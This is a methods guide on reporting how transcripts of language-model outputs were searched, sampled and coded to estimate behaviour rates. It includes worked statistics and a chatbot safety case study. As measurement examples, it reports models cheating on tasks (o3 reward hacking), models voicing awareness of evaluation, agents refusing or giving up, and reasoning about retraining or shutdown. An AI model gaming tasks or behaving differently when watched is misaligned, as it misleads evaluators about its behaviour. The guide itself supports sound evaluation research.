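# Reporting how large samples of model outputs were searched, sampled and coded

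## What a frequency claim depends on

A frequency claim is a statement that a behaviour occurs in a given number or share of a model's outputs. Developers of language models, and the institutes that test those models, often make such claims about how often a model refuses a request, cheats on a coding task, or remarks that someone is testing it. In its assessment of Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic reported that "verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning statements by the model that it is being evaluated, was "significantly higher than in prior models". A model that recognises a test may act differently in it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has warned that developers may then over- or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

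Researchers rarely read all the outputs behind such a number. These outputs are usually transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or task attempt: the prompts, the replies, any recorded reasoning, the tool calls (commands that the model sends to other software) and the tool results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its recent testing exercises, each the equivalent of dozens of pages. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it infeasible to check every transcript by hand for cheating and used language models as reviewers. Researchers therefore search, sample and classify transcripts, and the percentage they publish depends on these methods as well as on the model.

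### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a model attempt 5,000 tasks 20 times each and keeps all 100,000 transcripts. A researcher wants to know in what share of them the model says it is being tested. She searches the model's own words for a few phrases, such as "being tested" and "this is a test", and finds at least one in 1,200 transcripts. The developer announces that the model says it is being tested in 1.2% of transcripts.

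If a researcher searches 100,000 transcripts for a behaviour and the search returns 1,200, the unit is what she counts, here a transcript. Other researchers count messages, tasks or users. The denominator is the total number of units used to calculate the share, here 100,000. A hit is a unit that the search returns, whether or not it shows the behaviour, so each of the 1,200 transcripts is a hit.

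The 1.2% hit rate does not yet show how often the behaviour occurs, because a search can match text without the behaviour and miss text with it. A model working on software will write about "the function being tested" when discussing unit tests, which are small programs that check one piece of code, without suspecting that it is being tested itself. The model may also express that suspicion in words the search did not include. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how models reason about grading and monitoring that lie outside the story of a task. They found models using "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" as names for such oversight, and needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

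Now suppose people could read all 100,000 transcripts and settle every doubtful one. They find 800 in which the model actually writes that it is being tested.

| | Model says it is being tested | Model does not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns the transcript | 480 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Search does not return it | 320 | 98,480 | 98,800 |
| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

Three ratios describe how well the search did:

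- Precision is the share of hits that are correct: 480 of 1,200, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the search finds: 480 of 800, or 60%. Epidemiologists call it sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of units without the behaviour that the search correctly leaves alone: 98,480 of 99,200, or 99.3%.

The same ratios apply to a coder, the person or language model that classifies the transcripts, with positive labels in the place of hits.

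The true rate in this example is 0.8%, so the published figure is 50% too high. The search missed 40% of the true cases and added false hits equal to 90% of the true count. Because these errors can offset each other, a correct total is weak evidence of a good search. With only 320 false hits, the total would have been exactly 800 and the published rate correct, even though two fifths of the transcripts counted were the wrong ones.

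Even a specificity of 99.3% produces a large error here because the behaviour is rare. The search in the example wrongly returns under one per cent of the innocent transcripts, but that is 720 transcripts, nearly as many as all the genuine cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works this out for content that breaks a platform's rules. The relative error depends on the false positive rate (one minus specificity) divided by the true rate, so false positives add more to it as the category gets rarer. If the search wrongly returned one more percentage point of the innocent transcripts, it would add 992 false hits.

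### Five places where the rate can go wrong

The developer's 1.2% could be wrong because of an error in the search, or in the collection, sampling, coding or calculation.

A rate describes only the collection it was measured in. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models in a safety evaluation with the same models in comparable real use. Infobae reports that in the evaluation, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, depending on the model. In real use the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. Both ranges can be accurate, but a reader learns very little from either one without knowing which collection it came from.

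The description "in evaluations" is also too imprecise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed one OpenAI model through part of its training and tracked how often it voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations but stayed at zero on capability tests. Pooling equal numbers of outputs from both kinds of test would lower the later figure to 10.3% with no change in the model.

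The choice of unit can change a rate just as much. If the 800 cases in the invented example came from 40 tasks in which the model voiced the suspicion on all 20 attempts, the rate would be 0.8% of tasks. If they came from 800 tasks with one such attempt each, it would be 16%. Published rates also use different units. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about oversight in roughly 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in roughly 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates aren't directly comparable because a conversation can contain many turns, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn against comparing the rates between models.

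Researchers sample when there is too much to read. Our researcher could perhaps read all 1,200 hits in a few weeks, but she may prefer to read 100 and extrapolate. If the file is in task order and she takes the first 100, they could all come from five tasks. If she reads only hits, she can estimate the precision of her search but will learn nothing about the 320 cases it missed. Those are hard to find, because a random 1,000 of the transcripts that the search did not return would contain about three. The OpenAI rates above have the same limitation, since they count outputs that a reviewer first flagged and people then confirmed. Confirmation removes false positives but does not recover outputs that the flagging missed, so without a separate check for misses it is safest to read such a figure as a minimum.

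Coders then decide what each transcript shows, using a codebook of written categories, definitions, decision rules and examples. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had a language model score 3,000 outputs from each of six models, on a scale from 0 (no stated awareness of evaluation) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to it). Olmo3-32B scored above zero on 6.10% of its outputs, but most of these, 5.97% of all its outputs, scored 1, which stands for "weak or ambiguous". Only 0.13% scored 2 or 3, so the reported rate can differ by a factor of 47 on the same scores, depending on whether a score of 1 counts as awareness.

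Heidari and colleagues also told their scoring model to choose the lower category when in doubt. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures the same behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7, instead tells the scoring model that it is better to flag possible awareness than to miss it. Both instructions are defensible, but a reader who compares the results without knowing about them will mistake the effect of different codebooks for a difference between models.

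Coding also determines which behaviour the claim is about. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's measurements of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The rate at which the model spontaneously mentioned being evaluated fell from 11.0% in version 4.5 to 2.3% in version 4.6. When testers asked the model after the interaction, its rate of detecting evaluations rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. If both results were reported as "awareness of tests", they would seem to contradict each other. The claim in the invented example is about what the model says, so it doesn't support a conclusion about what the model can recognise.

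Last comes the arithmetic. Even a researcher who knows the error rates of her search may forget to use them, and simply divide hits by transcripts. What she gets is a mixture, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes out for language models that act as judges. In words:

observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

With the numbers from the table, genuine hits contribute 0.60 × 0.008 = 0.0048 and false hits contribute 0.00726 × 0.992 = 0.0072. They add up to 0.012, the developer's 1.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the general point that the raw rate from an imperfect judge is usually biased, and adds that such evaluations typically report it without a confidence interval.

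### Where the methods come from

Most of these methods come from older fields. Communication researchers have long counted themes in newspapers and broadcasts, a method called content analysis. They developed the codebook and the practice of having several people code the same material to see whether they agree. Precision and recall are the standard measures in information retrieval, the study of search systems.

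The methods for handling coder error come from epidemiology, where estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test is formally the same problem as estimating how common a behaviour is from an imperfect coder. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* examines Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction as applied to model judges. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 incident logs from UK police, uses a related correction. A language model labelled 3,850 segments of text for signs that somebody was vulnerable, people reviewed 250 of them, and the researchers used the model's errors in those 250 to adjust the totals. The estimated share fell for every type of vulnerability because the model had applied the labels too often.

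The practice is recent among AI evaluators, and much of it is still taking shape. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the agency pooled its experience of transcript review with UK AISI and other evaluators in a joint paper, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). According to this guide, exploring transcripts is not enough on its own to establish rigorous evidence.

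### Exploring and counting

Exploring outputs to discover what a model does calls for a different standard of proof from counting how often the model does it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, explain why with the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare, and suspected cases are easy to check by hand. A safety team may need only a handful of confirmed incidents, so it should search broadly, tolerate false positives and worry mainly about missed cases. An analyst who wants to estimate frequency has to attend to both false positives and false negatives.

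Exploration usually comes first, and it can be opportunistic. Kirgis and colleagues began their case study of a benchmark that simulates airline customer service by looking at tasks on which almost every agent failed and on which the more capable agents failed relatively more often. These tasks were not a representative sample, but they helped the researchers find out what can be wrong with a task and write a rubric based on what they found. Language models then judged the agents' answers, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, which is a count with a unit (tasks) and a denominator (50).

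The researcher in the invented example could likewise read a few dozen hits, find one in which the model plainly says that somebody has staged the scenario, and publish it. That transcript would be enough to show that the behaviour occurs. If she writes "in 1.2% of transcripts", her readers need to know which transcripts she searched and with what phrases, which ones she read, how she classified them, and how she calculated the percentage from those labels. They need the same information if she writes "rarely" or "more often than the previous model", since those are also frequency claims.

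## Defining the collection, the unit and the sample

### The collection

The developer who announced the 1.2% should say where the 100,000 transcripts came from, when the model produced them, which version of the model it was and what system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) it had. The developer should also report the sampling settings, especially the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Kirgis and colleagues sort this information into the inputs an agent receives, the steps it takes and the outputs it produces. They advise researchers to check that the logs contain the information their question requires, and call missing context the most common obstacle.

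The UK AI Security Institute describes its collection of 6,390 transcripts in useful detail. Nine models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are cybersecurity exercises that involve finding a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each task ten times, and each attempt produced one transcript. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right string, overran its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The Institute identifies the models by codes such as A1 and B4 instead of names. It withholds the system prompt to protect future tests, but reports that the prompt is 144 words long and tells the agent, among other things, to work without user input and to be tenacious. Readers need to know about the instruction to be tenacious if they want to judge how readily these models give up.

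The settings a researcher chose may not describe what the model did. The Institute set its four reasoning models, which can write out their thinking before they answer, to "high" reasoning, but A3 and A4 produced hardly any. B4 and B5 produced about as many tokens of reasoning as of ordinary output. The Institute used a language model to scan their messages, but the scans left out the reasoning, so a rate from them describes roughly half of what B4 and B5 wrote. In the invented example, such an omission could determine the result, since a suspicion may appear in a model's reasoning and never in its replies.

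Text that the surrounding software shows the model also belongs in the description. Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, in which error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later. A count of how often a model says it is being tested means something different in such a collection, because the model has seen text that strongly suggests a test.

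If the outputs come from conversations with real users, researchers should report whether those users agreed to the research. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations between a mental-health chatbot and users who had opted in to sharing their data. They warn that these users may differ from those who did not opt in in distress, trust or engagement, any of which could change how often a conversation turns to self-harm.

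Researchers usually clean a collection before they search it, and anything they remove can change the rate. Dubois and colleagues drop incomplete runs in their worked example, leaving 1,247 transcripts from four models. That number isn't divisible by four, so the models contributed unequally, and comparing them would require the count for each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, kept failed runs and scored them as wrong answers, because a failed run doesn't help a real user either. This is reasonable when measuring success, but in a count of remarks, a run that crashed before the model wrote anything adds to the denominator and can't add a case.

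Removing unfinished runs can also bias the rate. Suppose 6,000 of the example's 100,000 transcripts stopped at a token limit, and these long runs contain 240 of the 800 true cases. Removing them would lower the true rate from 0.8% to 0.6%. Researchers also need a rule for duplicates, since a script that retries a failed upload may save the same transcript twice. The simplest safeguard is to report the number of transcripts before cleaning and the number removed for each reason.

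### The unit

The UK AI Security Institute gives some of its results per attempt and others per message. It searched whole transcripts for fixed phrases and found a stock refusal in 30% of B4's attempts and 10% of B5's. It also found a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's attempts. It had a language model read the agents' messages one at a time to find behaviour that takes more varied forms, such as declaring the task unsolvable or asking the user for more information. B1, B2 and B3 did this kind of thing in 20–60% of their messages. These scans covered only ten unsolved and ten solved tasks.

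These figures don't show that B1 gave up more often than B4 refused, because the two results differ in unit, method and the tasks they cover. The unit alone can make a large difference to a figure. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. If the other 70% of transcripts averaged 200 messages and contained no refusals, B4 would have refused in 30% of its attempts but in about 60% of its messages, because the attempts in which it got stuck were also the longest.

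Even a "per message" rate can be calculated in two ways. The Institute calculated the share of marked messages in each transcript and then averaged those shares, so a short transcript counts as much as a long one. If one transcript has 5 marked messages out of 10 and another has none out of 990, this method gives 25%, while pooling all 1,000 messages gives 0.5%.

Readers lose track of such differences when shorter accounts repeat the results. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same study, lists an agent that refused in 10% of its attempts, "another" that set off the provider's policy detector in 30%, and several that resigned in about 30% of their messages. In the full study, the first two figures (10% and 31%) belong to the same model, B5. The shorter account also leaves out B4's refusals, which were three times as common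 as B5's.

When the transcript is the unit, its length affects the rate, because a longer transcript gives the model more chances to show the behaviour. If the invented transcripts contain 50 messages from the model on average and each of the 800 true cases contains a single remark, the rate is 0.8% per transcript and 0.016% per message. A second model with the same rate per message but 200 messages per transcript would make the remark in about 3.1% of its transcripts, if the remarks occur independently. Its rate per transcript would be about four times as high only because its transcripts are four times as long. In the Institute's collection, transcripts of fewer than 100 messages tended to be successful attempts, so a model that solves more tasks may score lower per transcript on almost any behaviour.

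If a task counts when the behaviour appears in at least one attempt, the rate per task depends in the same way on the number of attempts. The Institute reports that the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. With more attempts, the figure would have stayed the same or risen. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of occurring in each attempt, independently of the others, it appears at least once on 1% of tasks after one attempt and on 18% after 20.

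Researchers also have to decide which units belong in the denominator. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports how often o3, an OpenAI model, cheated on programming and research tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) in one suite of tasks and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) in another. Pooling the suites would give 3.9%, which holds for neither suite and depends mainly on how many runs METR made in each. All 39 cases in the first suite came from three tasks, and on one of them the model cheated in all 21 runs. METR lists the counts task by task, so readers can recalculate the rate with a different denominator. It also notes that the counts come from an earlier version of o3 and leave out a task on which it was unclear what should count as cheating.

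The unit should depend on the claim. A developer who wants to know how many people encounter a behaviour needs a rate per user, while one estimating how many alerts a monitoring system will produce probably needs a rate per message. A report can usefully give both, as OpenAI did for signs of suicidal thinking among its users.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every possible set of units of the chosen size is equally likely to be drawn, so every unit has the same chance of selection. The share of sampled units with a given feature then estimates the share in the collection without adjustment. To draw the sample, a researcher numbers the transcripts and lets a random number generator choose. She should report the seed, a starting number that fixes the generator's sequence, so that anyone with the same list in the same order and the same software can draw the same sample. If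 she also fixes the seed before reading any transcripts, she can't keep drawing until a sample suits her. Mustahsan and colleagues, for example, report that they took 50 random questions from the 824 in a test called FRAMES, using the seed 42. They drew 6.1% of the questions, a share called the sampling fraction.

In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the collection into groups, called strata, and then samples at random within each. The strata might be models, kinds of task or the results of a search. Stratifying guarantees that a small group appears in the sample and lets the researcher draw from it at a higher rate than from the rest.

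A purposive sample consists of units the researcher picked because she expected them to be informative. The UK AI Security Institute began by reading failed attempts at ten tasks to look for signs of software faults or of models not trying. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that came close to a message limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. A purposive sample is useful for exploration but can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows each transcript's chance of being chosen, and weighting can't correct for that afterwards. The Institute lists this as a limitation of its study and proposes a sampling procedure that would put statistical bounds on how common a feature is.

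Stratified samples with unequal fractions need a correction. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental-health crises that make up only 5% of conversations but matter a great deal, and recommend sampling these at a higher rate. They do not explain how to get back from such a sample to an overall rate. The formula is

estimated share = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + …

where p₁ is the share of cases found in the sample from the first stratum and W₁ is that stratum's share of the whole collection, and so on for the others.

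Suppose a collection holds 10,000 conversations, 500 of which involve a crisis, and a researcher wants to know how often the model gives dangerous advice. She reads 200 of the crisis conversations and 200 of the others.

| Stratum | Conversations | Read | Sampling fraction | Dangerous advice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 500 | 200 | 40% | 40 | 20% |
| Other | 9,500 | 200 | 2.1% | 2 | 1% |

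If she adds up the rows, she gets 42 cases in 400 conversations, or 10.5%. The weighted estimate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195, or just under 2%. The unweighted figure is more than five times too high because crises make up half of her sample but only a twentieth of the collection.

The estimate is also sensitive to the few cases found outside the crisis conversations. Each crisis conversation she read represents 2.5 conversations in the collection, while each of the others represents 47.5. The two cases among the others account for nearly half of the estimate, and a third would have raised it from 1.95% to 2.4%. Oversampling told her much more about crises, since a simple random sample of 400 would have contained only about 20 of them, but it did little to improve the estimate of the overall rate. Readers can see this only if she reports the size of each stratum, the number of conversations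 she read from it and the number of cases she found there. The researcher in the invented example can apply the same formula with hits and non-hits as her strata, if she has read some of each.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

The 100,000 invented transcripts come from only 5,000 tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. If an oddly named file makes the model suspicious in one attempt, the same file is there in the other 19. In an extreme case, METR found cheating in all 21 runs of one task.

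Statisticians measure this resemblance by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. Suppose the remark, which is either present or absent in each attempt, has a true rate of 0.8% and an ICC of 0.1. If the model makes the remark in one attempt at a task, the chance that it also does so in another attempt at that task is 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.992, or 10.7%, compared with 0.8% for an attempt at a task picked at random.

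The design effect is the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an estimated rate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on the cultural values of language models, credits it to the survey statistician Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of attempts per task. With m = 20 and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect, a calculation that *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses for repeated trials of one coding task. The 100,000 transcripts therefore carry about as much information as 34,500 independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so the correct margin is 1.7 times as wide as one that treats the transcripts as independent.

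An ICC of 0.1 is an assumption, and it may be too low. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question and measured ICCs of 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. With the GAIA values, the 100,000 transcripts would be equivalent to between about 6,400 and 14,800 independent ones. But these ICCs are for whether the agent answered correctly, and a passing remark may cluster more or less than correct answers do, so the researcher has to estimate the ICC from her own labels. If all 800 true cases came from 40 tasks on which the model made the remark every time, the ICC would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 5,000, the number of tasks. If they came from 800 different tasks, the ICC would be about zero and the effective sample size would be about 100,000.

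More attempts at the same tasks soon add little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the limit for a related case, in which a language model rates the same item several times. Any number of these ratings is equivalent to at most 1/ICC independent ones. By the same formula, 20 attempts at one of the invented tasks are equivalent to 6.9 independent attempts, and no number of attempts could be equivalent to more than 10. Adding tasks helps more. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each.

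Counting every attempt as independent is an easy mistake to make. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of attempts, which is right only if the ICC is zero, although their paper is about ICCs well above zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter, using results from Anthropic's models. Many questions in a reading test share a passage, and allowing for this made the standard error three times as large as the naive one on one test but only 10% larger on another, so the size of the correction can't be guessed. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions and, when a model answers each question several times, calculating the standard error from the average for each question. Another method, available in the software *evalci* (2026), is to resample whole clusters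 many times and measure how much the result varies.

These corrections become unreliable when there are few tasks. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the standard formulas for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Whether clustering matters depends on how the researcher drew her sample and what she claims about it. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues on this point. If she reads all 100,000 transcripts and claims only that the remark occurs in 0.8% of them, there is no sampling error for clustering to inflate. If she reads a simple random sample of 1,000 and claims something about the 100,000, she can ignore the design effect, because she drew the transcripts independently of their tasks. But if she draws 50 tasks and reads all 20 attempts at each, with an ICC of 0.1, her 1,000 transcripts give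 only as much information as 345 independent ones. The design effect also applies when she generalises from the 5,000 tasks to others like them, and most readers will interpret a claim about "the model" that way.

### When the count is zero

A researcher who reads 600 transcripts and finds no case can report the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result, but she can't report a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no case in n independent random units is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 600, the upper bound with 95% confidence is about 3/600, or 0.5%.

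Even a low bound often allows for many missed cases. In the invented example, 320 of the 98,800 transcripts that the search did not return are true cases. A random sample of 600 of them would contain no cases about one time in seven. The researcher could then correctly state that the rate among the unreturned transcripts was probably below 0.5%, which allows for up to 494 missed cases. To lower the bound to 0.1%, she would have to read 3,000 transcripts without finding a case.

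The rule holds only for random samples. Six hundred transcripts picked because they looked interesting can't give a bound on how often the behaviour occurs in the collection. Clustering also raises the bound. If the 600 were all the attempts at 30 tasks, with an ICC of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 207 independent transcripts, and the bound for tasks of this kind would be roughly 1.4%. Whoever read the transcripts must also have recognised the behaviour wherever it occurred.

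### Twenty thousand mental-health conversations

Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three in their study of Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. They wanted to know how often a user showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm and received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. They drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. All the users had opted in, and each conversation had at least three messages, including at least one from the user and one from Ash.

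A language model read every conversation four times and flagged those with possible signs of risk. Ash has a separate safety classifier, which shows the user a banner with crisis resources. Two psychologists reviewed each conversation that the model had flagged but the classifier had not detected, and a third settled disagreements. In September, a conversation went to review if the model flagged it in any of the four readings. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four.

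| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the language model | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Missed by the classifier and reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The headline failure rate is 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The same three failures are 0.015% of the conversations sampled and 3.75% of those in which clinicians confirmed a risk. The paper's methods section defines the headline rate as the share of failures among conversations that the language model flagged and the classifier missed. By that definition, the denominator is 344 and the rate is 0.87%. The 800 conversations were also selected under two different thresholds, since 318 of those from September had only one or two flags and would not have met the December threshold. None of those 318 was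 a failure, which is some evidence that the stricter December threshold did not exclude many failures.

All of these rates depend on what the language model flagged. To avoid this dependence, Stamatis and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 from the 20,000 conversations and had clinicians read them without knowing how the model or the classifier had labelled them. The clinicians found signs of risk in six conversations, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Since the sample contained no conversations with signs of risk but no crisis resources, the rule of three gives an upper bound on such failures of 0.5% of all conversations.

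For a user at risk, the relevant denominator is the number of conversations that contained any risk, which was only six of the 600. Six successes out of six are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 46%. The study reports the same calculation for the language model's recall, which was six out of six with an interval from 54.1% to 100%. A random sample of 600 was too small to show much about an event that occurs in one conversation in a hundred, and Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small to detect rarer kinds of failure.

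They also list three rates that they do not estimate: the rate of missed risk among all conversations, the rate among users who had not consented, and the rate of failures that the language model, the classifier and the clinicians all missed. The 0.5% figure is only an upper bound on the first rate, which could lie anywhere from about 0.015%, the share of the sample made up by the three known failures, to 0.5%. They have no data on the second rate, and more reading by the same clinicians would not reveal the third.

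## Reporting the search and testing what it misses

### What makes a search repeatable

If the developer reports only that a researcher searched for "a few phrases", an outsider with the same 100,000 transcripts could not reproduce the 1,200 hits. He would need the exact strings or regular expressions she used. A regular expression is a pattern that can match several strings, so `test(ed|ing)` matches both "tested" and "testing".

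Anyone repeating the search would also need its matching rules. *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether a text is safe, describes a program that finds each verdict by searching for the words UNSAFE and SAFE. The program has to look for UNSAFE first, because "unsafe" contains "safe". Similarly, a search for "test" returns "latest" and "protest" unless the researcher restricts it to whole words. Capital letters, British and American spellings, curly apostrophes and a line break in the middle of a phrase can all make a search miss text that a person would recognise.

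The researcher also has to report which parts of the transcripts she searched. If a task includes a file with the sentence "this is a test", searching the tool results for that sentence will return every attempt in which the model opened the file, whatever the model wrote about it. She should also report which languages her search phrases were in, since a search for English phrases will miss a remark in Chinese.

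Some search tools stop after a fixed number of results. If hers had stopped at 1,000, the developer would have reported 1.0%. *Garbage in, Garbage Out* (Kim, Huang and Emery, 2016), which proposed a reporting standard for health research on social media, warned of this problem on Twitter, where rate limits on the public data streams could hide a sudden surge of messages.

A record of the invented search could look like this:

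| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Collection | 100,000 transcripts: 5,000 tasks, 20 attempts each |
| Text searched | The model's replies and recorded reasoning; no prompts, tool calls or tool results |
| Strings | "being tested", "this is a test", "testing me", "test scenario" |
| Matching | Whole words; capitals ignored; line breaks treated as spaces |
| Languages | English only |
| Software | Python 3.13, `re` module, with the script attached |
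| Limit on results | None |
| Pilot set | 10,000 transcripts from 500 other tasks |
| Tried and dropped | "evaluation" (2 of 50 pilot hits were cases) |

The record should also include any rules that combine or exclude terms. If she added "but not 'unit test'" to remove the software hits, she would also lose any transcript in which the model writes a unit test and later remarks that it is being tested itself. Reviewers of medical literature searches can look for such mistakes with *Table 9 PRESS*, a checklist from Canada's drug agency (CDA-AMC). It covers unintended exclusions caused by NOT and the number of hits for each line of the search.

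A seemingly minor search rule can substantially change a count. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 1.5 million messages to chatbots for abuse. In messages of more than 800 characters, they accepted a match only in the first 400 or last 200 characters, because abusive words in the middle of a long message often come from pasted text. This rule removed 21% to 25% of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual coercion.

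Overall figures for a keyword list can hide large differences between its terms. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) tested a list for finding privileged documents, which a party to a lawsuit may withhold from the other side. The list had 95% recall and 20% precision. Nearly a third of its terms had a precision below 1% and together found only 1% of the privileged documents, while 6% of the terms found 82%. If researchers report hits and precision for each term, readers can see which few terms the count depends on.

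Researchers can also search by meaning. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The search then returns the pieces closest to a query such as "the model suspects a test". This can find remarks that share no words with the query, but there is no list of search strings to report. Researchers should report the embedding model and its version, the exact query, how they cut long transcripts into pieces, and the cut-off for how similar a piece must be to count as a hit. If they take the 1,000 closest pieces instead of setting a cut-off, they will get 1,000 hits from any large collection, even one in which the model never mentions a test.

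Readers most need the exact search terms when a search finds nothing. *Context Over Content* reports a rate of zero, across 4,560 items, for signs in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that the model was considering the consequences of its verdicts. The paper lists its search strings, which include "retrain", "shut down", "my verdict will", "production" and "consequence", so readers can tell that a worry phrased as "they may replace the model" would not have counted. They may also be surprised that a word as ordinary as "consequence" never appeared in so much reasoning about safety. A search accidentally run on an empty field also returns nothing, so it is worth planting a transcript that contains one of the phrases and checking that the search finds it.

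### Building the terms and freezing them

Kim and colleagues built a search for tweets about e-cigarettes in several rounds. They started with the names of devices, brands and behaviours and tried each term on Twitter. They dropped a term if more than 70% of the tweets it returned were irrelevant, or if it returned fewer than ten tweets in a month. When unfamiliar words kept appearing next to their terms, they looked these up and tested them too, until they found no more that seemed important. They also excluded tweets containing both "atomizer" and "perfume", which were probably about perfume bottles.

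Dropping imprecise terms can be a mistake when the behaviour is rare. A term that returns 400 transcripts, 40 of them genuine cases, would fail the 70% rule, but dropping it might lose those 40 cases. Xu, Farkouh and colleagues (2022), in *Local TV News Coverage of Racial Disparities in COVID-19*, put recall ahead of precision because people would read every hit and could discard the false ones. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who publishes the number of hits without reading them.

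Missed cases are a good source of new search terms. *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) describes how analysts did this for scientific articles. They chose journals devoted to one of the goals, took the articles their queries had missed, and used TF-IDF to find the words distinctive of those articles. TF-IDF gives a high score to words that are frequent in one document and rare in most others.

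The researcher needs a pilot set of transcripts for trying out terms, which she then leaves out of the count. Xu and colleagues developed their terms on broadcasts from dates that they did not sample later. In the invented example, the pilot transcripts should come from different tasks, because attempts at the same task resemble each other. If she adjusted her terms on the transcripts she was counting, she would see the rate move with each change and might unintentionally stop when it looked right. When the terms are ready, she should freeze them by recording the list with a date and changing nothing until the count is finished.

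Researchers often don't report how they revised their search terms. *Methods for Coding Tobacco-Related Twitter Data* reviewed 27 studies and found that all of them had generated a list of keywords, but only four discussed how they had dropped some terms and added others.

### Testing for missed cases

Dubois and colleagues found clear refusals that their keyword search had missed. Stryker and colleagues introduced a test for such errors in *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006). The test compares search results with human judgements of relevance to measure recall and precision. They used a search for news reports about cancer as their example, and argued that media researchers who took their material from databases had largely ignored sampling error.

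Xu and colleagues applied the test to 100 news clips that people had coded. Eleven of the clips were about racial disparities in COVID-19. The search returned 26 clips, including ten of the eleven, for a recall of 91% and a precision of 38%. It missed the eleventh because of a transcription error, and some of the false hits used "black" as an ordinary colour, as in "black bear". Because only eleven clips were relevant, the recall estimate is imprecise, with an exact 95% interval from 59% to almost 100%.

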